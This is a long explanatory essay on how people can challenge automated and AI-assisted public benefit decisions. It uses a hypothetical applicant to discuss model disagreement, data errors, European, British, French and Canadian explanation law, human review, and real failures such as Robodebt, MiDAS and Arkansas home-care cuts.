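Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose Petrie's council trains 20 models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, and 12 would refuse her while eight would approve her. Twelve models are wrong about her if her features warrant approval, and eight are wrong if they warrant refusal, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of misjudging her. In general, the chance is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares, those that would approve her and those that would refuse her, provided that the data about her are correct and the council has no good reason to prefer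 the model it chose.

The 40 per cent is the chance of error before anyone knows which model the council picked and what it decided. It is not the chance that Petrie's refusal was wrong, which depends on whether her features warranted approval, and the models disagree about that. She can fairly say that the council's evidence did not settle her case. Agreement among the models would not settle it either, because none of the 20 has any information about her sister.

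This kind of disagreement may affect only a minority of people. Singh and Castillo (2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*) studied the system that Catalonia's prisons use to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. They built 78 models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a given person 91 per cent of the time. Conflicting predictions were concentrated among about 30 per cent of the people, mostly those close to the cut-off.

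They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". This rule wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43 per cent for single scoring models trained on the same data. It also missed 31 per cent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17 per cent for the single models. The system in use missed 84 per cent, so the rule would be a large improvement on current practice. Under a similar rule, Petrie's council would refuse an applicant only if every model's result was a refusal, and it would pay Petrie without waiting for her to complain. It would also pay more people who had misreported. Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual, and a refusal for suspected dishonesty is close to a punitive decision.

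A less demanding option is to treat disagreement between versions of a model as a warning. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend that developers retrain their models, record how often the versions disagree about each person, and give that information to the institution using the system. Petrie's caseworker could then see that the versions disagreed about her and investigate before refusing.

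Disagreement between models is weaker grounds for complaint when an official makes the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models put more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. The university had no score cut-offs and its officers read the whole application. Petrie's council, by contrast, refuses everyone who scores 70 or more, so a different model could have changed her result directly.

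### Wrong data and missing facts

Incorrect data can be stronger grounds for reversal if correcting them changes the result. Suppose the council uses the scorecard described earlier, which adds 4 points for each change of address, and one old record misspells Petrie's street. The software counts a move to the misspelt street and a move back, so two of her three recorded changes of address are false. Without them she scores 66, and the council should approve her. But if the misspelling is in her latest record, it adds only one false change, so her corrected score is 70 and the council still refuses her.

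With a scorecard, Petrie can do this sum herself once she has seen her data, and European data-protection law gives her some right to see it. With a black-box model, she would need the council to rerun the corrected application. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have limited "what-if" access to the model so that they can rerun it themselves. They add that a council could hardly reject such a result without casting doubt on its own model.

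Petrie's best evidence, though, is about her sister, and the council has no data on that. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if considering it would reverse the decision. They prove that an institution that makes the best possible use of its information should never expect to make more wrong decisions when it gets more information. This holds on average, and a caseworker who uses new evidence poorly could still do worse with it.

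How much weight the council should give new evidence depends on how easily a dishonest applicant could produce it. Suppose 100 applicants score 74, and 74 of them misreported. A relative would sign a letter saying the money was a loan repayment for 59 of the 74 who misreported and 23 of the 26 who did not. Among the 82 people with letters, 72 per cent misreported, so the council would still refuse them. Now suppose that four of the 74 and 16 of the 26 could produce an old bank statement recording the original transfer to the relative. Only 20 per cent of the people with such a statement misreported, so the council should approve them.

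The attribution letter helps Petrie here, despite the theorems. It identifies the deposits as the problem, so she knows to look for the old bank statement, although it does not prove that the model misjudged her.

People also seem better at disputing facts than at disputing a model's reasoning. In the credit-card experiment by Belton and colleagues, participants challenged the refusal based on a false record far more often than the other wrong refusals.

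### Letting people ask the questions

One counterfactual rarely contains the information a person needs, so Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Petrie might ask what her score would be without the cash deposits, with one address, or with a different nationality. She could then test her own suspicions instead of depending on the council's choice of explanation.

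The limit is necessary because someone who can ask enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But it also means that people can waste their questions. Petrie might ask about having a single employer and learn that she would have scored 68, which is true but doesn't help her because she has two. Huang and Grote suggest that people could start with their most plausible suspicion or spread their questions across different subjects. They doubt that this will be enough, since someone may know all the relevant facts about her life without realising that they matter. They therefore want caseworkers to help people choose questions and interpret the answers. Such a caseworker would be working for Petrie, unlike the one who signs the council's refusals.

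### Who has to find the mistake

The proposals differ most in who does the work. Questions to the model and overruling evidence leave the work to the applicant, who may be short of time, money and confidence. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that overruling evidence reverses the usual roles, because the applicant has to explain to the institution why the new fact should change its decision. Asking every applicant to check her data before the decision would shift part of the work to the council, and a lowest-score rule would shift more. Both would also help people who never complain.

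Applicants may also be unable to use the information they get. Petrie can recognise a misspelt street, but she is unlikely to know what follows from a 12 to 8 split among models. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes that institutions explain why the designers made their choices, such as why they used one data source and not another, and write these explanations for the people affected or their legal representatives. A welfare lawyer could use an explanation of why cash deposits count against applicants at all, but most people would need an adviser to make use of it.

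Institutions worry that the same information will help people cheat. Someone with an undeclared job could question the model to learn how many cash deposits he can safely make. Huang and Grote accept that people may manipulate their details, and warn that people who are already well off would be best at it, which could increase inequality. Unlimited questions could reveal most of the scoring rule, but showing an applicant her own records or accepting an old bank statement reveals little about it. A council could reduce the risk by allowing questions only after a refusal and requiring documents for any correction.

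Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the institution wants to get each case right, so a person with good evidence only has to present it. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. Petrie's council saves money whenever a refusal stands. If its own staff decide how many questions she may ask and whether her bank statement is convincing, nobody impartial judges her evidence.

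## Do explanation laws require reliable systems?

Data-protection and administrative law can entitle Petrie to an explanation of the council's refusal or a review by a person, and can require the council to show that its system works. Most of the laws in force provide an explanation and a review for at least some decisions, but very few require evidence of accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires the most evidence, but it may not apply until August 2030 to a scoring system already in use.

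The table covers the main duties on public bodies. The GDPR is the EU's data-protection law, and Britain has its own amended version, the UK GDPR. Canada's directive is a government policy that binds federal departments.

| Duty | Decisions covered | Explanation | Evidence of accuracy | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Automated | Yes, on request | Only indirectly | Yes, on request |
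| AI Act, Article 86 (formally since August 2026) | Automated and AI-assisted, if the system is high-risk | Yes, on request | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 and 26 (from December 2027, or by August 2030 for older public systems) | The same | To the institution, not the applicant | Yes | Oversight while the system is in use |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C (since February 2026) | Automated | Yes | No | Yes, on request |
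| French administrative and data-protection law | Automated and AI-assisted | Yes, on request | No | Yes, on appeal |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Automated and AI-assisted | Yes | Partly, through bias tests and peer review | Yes, for higher-impact systems |

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A benefit office would normally use the last of these. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions that right only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

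The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that made her credit look very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had already done its duty.

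CK went back to court, where an expert said she needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the firm's account.

The Court of Justice required a shorter explanation. An institution must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, but an institution must still provide an explanation when the process is complex. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, telling CK how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

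By this standard, Petrie's placebo letter and the letter stating the general rule would both fail, because neither tells her which of her data the council used. The letter listing her data does, but the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the institution used the data, which the list doesn't explain. The attribution and counterfactual letters would probably pass.

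The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the firm's account of CK's score conflicted with the result that lost her the contract, it would have to explain the difference. The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true, but the Court did not require this. She can check her personal data by using a separate right to a copy of it, and Petrie could use the same right to find her misspelt street. If a firm says that other information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

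This judgment is the best evidence against the suspicion that explanation duties exist to make people feel better. The Court said the right exists mainly to let people put their point of view and contest the decision, which it reasoned they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. A letter that reassured CK without giving her anything she could challenge would be unlawful, even if she thought the letter fair.

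But the judgment does not deal with how often the system is wrong. A lender that misjudges a quarter of its applicants could explain its decisions as lawfully as one that misjudges one in a hundred. The right to an explanation also depends on people having the stamina to use it. CK was still in litigation over a €10 contract more than five years after she first won.

An earlier case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), limits how institutions can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produces scores for lenders that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a refused borrower could be left without an explanation from either company, since the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score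 and the agency could say that it had made no decision. A council would therefore find it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign whatever a supplier's score implies.

The same judgment contains the closest thing to a reliability requirement in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The Court held that when a law authorises such decisions, its safeguards must include appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise the risk of errors. The Court took this requirement from the GDPR's preamble. It did not set a maximum error rate or give people like Petrie a right to see a system's error rate.

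### Accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act does require accuracy, but not in the article that gives people explanations. The relevant articles apply to high-risk systems, including those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and Article 9 requires developers to test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Under Article 13, developers must tell the institution using the system how accurate it is, including for particular groups where appropriate. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the institution to assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

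The applicant's right comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which lets a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an official makes with the system's help, so Petrie could use it even if a caseworker had read her file. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful for the AI-assisted decisions that the GDPR leaves out.

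Article 86 does not entitle Petrie to the accuracy figures that the developer must give the council. The council could know that its system was wrong about one in four people with irregular earnings and still explain her refusal properly without mentioning that error rate.

The two sets of rules now also start at different times. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on accuracy, testing and oversight until 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and a lack of guidance.

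People therefore formally have a right to explanations for 16 months before the systems have to be accurate. The right may be of little use during that time, because the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk, and it is unclear how Article 86 works without them.

Older systems have even longer to comply. The Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports the criticism that this weakens the law when it matters most. The criticism has less force for public bodies because they have a final deadline, but a council that bought its scoring software in 2025 could still refuse people for five years before the Act required any evidence that the software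 was accurate.

### Whether explanation methods can meet the legal standard

If the law requires an explanation of what a system actually did, the usual methods for producing one may not be good enough. In 2024 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and colleagues checked these methods against the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area needs explanations with different properties, which current methods do not fully provide. The biggest gaps were in showing that an explanation correctly describes the model and how confident a reader should be in it.

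Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to score explanation methods against the Act's requirements. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short, but that need not cover the model's whole rationale. The technical documentation that developers must prepare, by contrast, has to be complete and detailed. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings. SHAP scored highest for Article 86, with 0.8 out of 1. The same formula gives 0.4 for LIME, which was rated 2 for faithfulness and 1 for stability.

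These scores can help a developer choose between methods, but Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove any method is lawful. The ratings are expert judgements, revised from ChatGPT's initial estimates, and only show how the methods compare with each other. SHAP's top scores for faithfulness also assume an exact calculation, but a council will usually have an approximation.

None of the properties concerns whether the decision was right, so a council could get full marks for accurately explaining a biased model.

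### France and Canada

Since 2016, France has had an explanation law specifically for public administration. An authority that uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone must say so in the decision. If the person asks, the authority must explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and how it weighted the factors in their case. Under this law, Petrie would receive something close to the scorecard letter, with its 5 points per deposit.

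A fully automated decision that omits the notice is void, and officials must decide any administrative appeal themselves. France's Constitutional Council added in 2018 that an authority must be able to explain in detail how the software handled a case, and therefore cannot base decisions solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without its control. This requirement does not exclude a system that the authority understands but that is wrong, so the scorecard would be lawful even if irregular deposits predicted nothing.

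Canada requires more before a system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to tell people before a decision that software will make all or part of it, and to explain afterwards how and why they reached it. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that these requirements apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

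Departments must also complete and publish an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels. According to the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, from level 2 upward they must commission a peer review and publish it, or a plain-language summary, before using the system. The law firm Osler notes that people must be able to challenge the decisions, and that more serious systems can require human involvement and a senior official's approval. A government review of the directive, the *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, proposed extending pre-launch tests to bias in the model itself, which the directive now requires.

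These checks are useful because qualified experts examine the system before it is used, and the public can read their findings. But bias tests compare groups, so a system that is wrong equally often for every group can pass them. The directive's duty to explain decisions doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Canada's immigration department is bound by the directive, yet it sent Kémy Adé a letter that mentioned wiring control circuits, which she had never done.

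### Britain's right of challenge

Until February 2026, British law included the GDPR's general ban on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, and allowed most others. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

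Article 22C of the UK GDPR lists four safeguards. The institution must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, have a person intervene, and contest it. None of these safeguards requires the system to be accurate.

The regulator has tried to fill some of the gap with draft guidance. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells institutions to explain the actual outcome for the person, including which factors contributed, and not simply to repeat their privacy notice. It also says they should be able to verify the system's results and keep a record of the key points in each decision. The guidance uses "must" for providing the explanation but only "should" for verification. It was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A later code will have more force because courts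 will have to take it into account.

The ICO also suggests that institutions track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may indicate a fault in the system. This is sensible, but the number of reversals depends on who asks for a review. Suppose two councils each wrongly refuse 100 people. One sends clear letters, 60 people ask for a review, and the council reverses all 60 refusals. The other sends vague, polite letters, only ten people ask, and it reverses all ten. The second council's system would appear better because its letters led fewer people to ask for a review.

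### People as a safeguard

Nearly all of these laws rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 such policies in 2022 and raised two objections. First, he argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job the policies give them, and the experiments on overreliance described earlier mostly support this. Second, he argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or contentious systems. Officials and suppliers can blame the person who signed off on a decision, even though that person had little chance of noticing the error.

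Green proposed shifting the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This standard is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires developers to make oversight possible and to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. An agency can comply with Article 14 without counting how many errors its staff catch. Petrie's council could get the evidence Green wants by running the test with deliberately wrong files on its own caseworkers.

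The objection is strongest against review before the decision, when an official sees the same file as the software. The ICO distinguishes this "human involvement" from "human intervention", which happens after the decision, at the affected person's request. A reviewer after the decision should have the authority to change the result and consider any new evidence. If Petrie sends her sister's old bank statement, the reviewer has information the model never had, so there is less reason to expect the reviewer to repeat the model's mistake.

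The first kind of review can take away the right to the second. In both the GDPR and the UK GDPR, the special safeguards apply only when nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a caseworker glances at Petrie's file for two minutes, the council may be able to claim that Article 22C does not apply. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* describes a similar problem in British recruitment. Many organisations said that people reviewed the software's results, but the reviews were inconsistent or superficial, and applicants did not know that a machine was in effect deciding. British ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation, and requiring reviewers to have enough time, and sometimes to disagree, would narrow the loophole.

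### Officials who do not ask whether the system works

English law may already require more of officials than Article 22C does. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that officials who rely on AI must make reasonable inquiries into whether it is reliable. Huq bases this argument on a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools and abandon a reorganisation that the government had approved. Because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, the education secretary doubted that the council could choose the pupils in time and ordered it to go ahead with the reorganisation.

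The minister lost in the House of Lords. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

Petrie's council needs to decide whether she misreported her circumstances. A score of 74 helps only if the council knows how often people with that score have misreported. Huq therefore argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials must investigate the system's suitability as well as the facts of the case. How thoroughly they must investigate depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. Unlike Article 22C, this duty would cover a refusal that a caseworker had read and signed.

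But courts enforce the duty lightly. An authority decides for itself how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that the missing information had to be so important that the decision was irrational without it. It was not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable.

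Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes central information once an authority relies heavily on the system. Huq's view is easier for a court to adopt because it doesn't change the law. The general idea also has a precedent in a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex.

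A council that had asked its supplier nothing would fail Huq's version of the test. One that had accepted the supplier's figure of 95 per cent accuracy without asking about people with irregular earnings, for whom accuracy was 75 per cent, might still pass, because a judge could think it careless without thinking it irrational. Petrie would have a better chance under Craig's stricter test, but under either test she would have to take the council to court, and she would first need some reason to suspect the system.

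## What has exposed faulty government decision systems?

Before Petrie could take the council to court, she would need some reason to suspect its system. Five real cases show how such suspicions have arisen. Governments in Arkansas, Michigan, Australia and South Africa used faulty software on thousands or millions of people until somebody sued. Amsterdam first tested its system on live applications, then dropped it.

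| System | What it decided | What people learned | How often it was wrong | What exposed the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care, from 2016 | Weekly hours of paid care | Their new hours, but too little about the new method | Unknown; coding mistakes affected hundreds | Disclosure in a lawsuit |
| Michigan unemployment benefit, 2013–15 | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | That they had misled the agency, but not the evidence | 85% of fully automated findings | Lawsuits, then the agency's own review |
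| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–19 | Whether people had to repay benefits | That their reported income did not match tax records | Every debt resting only on averaged income was invalid | Test cases in court |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check, 2023 | Which welfare applications to investigate | The design let the city give the factors behind a score | No better than caseworkers | A pilot |
| South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant | Whether an applicant was poor enough | A short ground, such as income found in a bank account | Disputed; the challengers say a third | A lawsuit with applicants' sworn statements |

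### What the systems did

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how much help disabled and elderly people needed at home. The state paid the parents of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, to care for him 56 hours a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). In January 2016 the state switched to a formula that sorted the programme's 8,800 members into groups by their diagnoses and questionnaire answers. Most were then limited to fewer than 40 hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Ledgerwood and others sued, alleging an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

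Michigan's software, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed sum. The notice accused people of intentionally misleading the agency but did not specify what they had supposedly concealed.

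Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian debt-recovery scheme, used simple arithmetic. Suppose a cleaner earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Tax records would show A$26,000 for the year. Robodebt would divide that by 26, treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, and ask for money back. But the law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight. Even if the department had explained its calculation fully and truthfully, the debt would still have been unlawful.

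Amsterdam tried hard to build a good system. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city chose a model whose workings people can read, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out nationality and other sensitive details. When tests still showed bias against migrants, the developers adjusted the training data to correct it.

South Africa pays its Social Relief of Distress grant, 370 rand a month (about $23), to adults with almost no income. Software checks applicants against government databases and looks for bank deposits above 624 rand a month. allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026) describes a hypothetical unemployed person who collects relatives' contributions to an aunt's funeral and is then refused the grant because of the deposits. The case resembles Petrie's,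 but the rule is simpler. The applicant would understand the reason for the refusal and know that it was mistaken.

### How often they were wrong

Michigan has the best figures, because the agency reviewed its past decisions. Its first review covered 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong, which is the figure people usually quote. The completed review, in 2017, covered 40,195 such findings and put the error rate at 85 per cent. Among another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped, but an error rate of 44 per cent means that their involvement was not much of a safeguard.

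In Australia, the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Some of them probably did owe something, but nobody knows how many, because income averaging could not show whether a person owed money.

There is no error rate for Arkansas, because counting errors would have required an independent measure of how much care each person needed. A cut in hours was not necessarily an error, since a nurse may have been generous under the old system, which the state argued invited favouritism. But the software certainly did not work as its designers intended. The Markup (2020) reported that the supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

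The South African figures need the most care. In the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the challengers cited an estimate that the checks falsely rejected 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Researchers had inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and from how often people move in and out of work, without re-examining a sample of refusals. The judge recorded the estimate as the challengers' submission, but he found that both kinds of check wrongly exclude eligible people, and the government accepted that its databases were unreliable. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the challengers put the database error rate at 33 per cent on appeal.

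When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month, according to the judgment. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the updated digital application process. But the rules also lowered the income limit, and applications fell by almost the same proportion, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. The share of applications approved was 69 per cent both before and after, so an official monitoring only that share would have missed the loss of more than seven million applicants.

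### Who found the errors

In all four lawsuits, people sued because the system's result contradicted something they knew about their own lives. One Arkansan, for example, knew that she still could not get out of bed alone. None of the lawsuits began with a good explanation of the system. The details of what had gone wrong came later, when a court made the government produce them.

Exposing the faulty formula in Arkansas took years. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state had not adequately told people how their hours were now set, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In May 2018 a state court barred the formula until the state adopted it properly, because the public notice had not described the nature of the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Both rulings concerned notice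 and did not decide whether the hours were right. The coding mistakes came to light only because the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand information during the lawsuits. Axios reported that their lead lawyer, Kevin De Liban, also learned that the state had never projected how large the cuts would be.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the method, thinks ordinary people don't need to understand it. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told a reporter, in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. This is the reliabilist position again, and it is a reasonable argument about the design. But the studies behind the design don't show that a miscoded copy of it works. The owner of a broken washing machine also notices the dirty clothes, whereas a state that mistakenly cuts someone's care sees only a lower bill.

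A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that Australian government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions began rejecting averaged debts. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to the next level, where it would have had to defend averaging in public. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero before the court could rule. Later that year, in a second case brought by Deanna Amato, the department conceded that it had no valid basis for the debt.

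The Commonwealth Ombudsman's inquiry into Robodebt in April 2017 is the most uncomfortable case for anyone who favours better explanations, because it examined how well the scheme explained itself but left the unlawful rule alone. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, found the scheme's letters unclear and unhelpful. He recommended clearer ones, but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. The department improved its communication and kept averaging people's income for another two and a half years. The royal commission found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman, so he was not simply careless.

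South Africa's agency also knew about the problem, and the High Court noted that the agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports. The judge struck down the database and bank checks, ruled that "income" means money received regularly, and ended a ban on new evidence in appeals. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but warned that having staff handle about 15 million people's cases would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the grant, and the government is delaying the grant's replacement until the court rules.

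These cases are a selected sample, famous because they went badly and because lawyers, judges or journalists documented them. If lawsuits exposed four out of every 100 faulty systems, and agencies' own staff quietly found and fixed 40, a list compiled from news reports would consist almost entirely of cases exposed by lawsuits. The cases can show that a system may fail on a very large scale even when everyone it affects receives a letter about the decision, but they can't establish how often government software fails or that courts are the best way to find failures.

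### Does having to give reasons make officials more careful?

The duty to give reasons might also work before any letter goes out, by making officials look harder at the file.

In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments on accountability, in which people expect to justify their judgements to somebody else. Accountability did not reliably improve judgement. People thought more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned, before making up their minds, that they would answer to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to be well informed, concerned with accuracy, more interested in the process than in a particular result, and entitled to ask for reasons.

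People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to say it. If they had already committed to a decision, having to explain it made them defend it more firmly. Accountability also didn't give people knowledge they lacked, and it made some errors worse. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. A caseworker with a thick file on Petrie could make the same mistake with her changes of address.

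A benefit letter meets few of these conditions. The applicant is entitled to ask for reasons, but she usually knows little about the system, and everyone knows which result she wants. A tribunal is a much better audience because its members are informed and the official cannot be sure how they will see the case. The duty to give reasons should therefore do the most good where a caseworker expects that a tribunal may read them. It should do the least good where software fills in a template after the decision, because nobody is then thinking about the case. There, the duty might at most make the system's designers more careful, once, before it goes into use.

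The little evidence there is from public bodies points the same way. The legal scholar Daniel Ho ran a randomised trial with food-safety inspectors in King County, Washington, in which half of the staff spent four months in peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurants, recorded violations separately and then compared notes. They disagreed in about 60 per cent of the inspections. The peer-reviewed inspectors later detected more violations and became more consistent with one another. However, comparing notes with a colleague who has seen the same kitchen is very different from explaining a decision to an applicant in a letter.

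South Africa's Constitutional Court made a stronger claim in a 2009 case about free water in Johannesburg, which the High Court quoted in the grant case. The city had kept revising its policy during the litigation, and the Court wrote that having to explain the policy "shone a bright, cold light on the policy that undoubtedly revealed flaws". That is a judge's impression of a single case, and the Court hedged on whether the litigation had caused the revisions. Robodebt officials, by contrast, had to account for their scheme to an ombudsman and a tribunal, and responded by protecting it.

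The third route to warranted trust therefore works only in limited circumstances. If Petrie knows only that her council must give reasons, she has little evidence that it decides carefully. She would have more if she knew that a tribunal regularly reads the council's reasons and publishes its findings.

### Measuring errors directly

The easiest way for an institution to try to measure how often its system is wrong is to run it on old cases before anyone depends on it. Arkansas had records of nurses' assessments going back to 2005. If it had put the same people through the formula and compared the results with the hours of care the nurses had given them, it would have learned that about half of them stood to lose care. A gap that large would not have shown whether the nurses or the formula was right, but it would have been a reason to look at individual cases, and a few files on people with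 cerebral palsy might have revealed the coding mistake.

A pilot on live cases is a better way to expose faults. In Amsterdam's pilot, caseworkers and the model assessed the same applications. The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real problems, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the ones that deserved investigation. The developers had removed the original bias, but the model showed a new one against Dutch nationals and women. No one could have predicted these problems from the model's design, even though it was readable. The city ended the project in late 2023.

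Pilots also have limits, because they compare the system with officials, who make mistakes too, and cover only the months in which they run. For example, the pilot of the DWP's housing-benefit algorithm suggested that nearly two thirds of the claims the algorithm flagged would prove to be wrong, but over the next three years only about a third were, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained.

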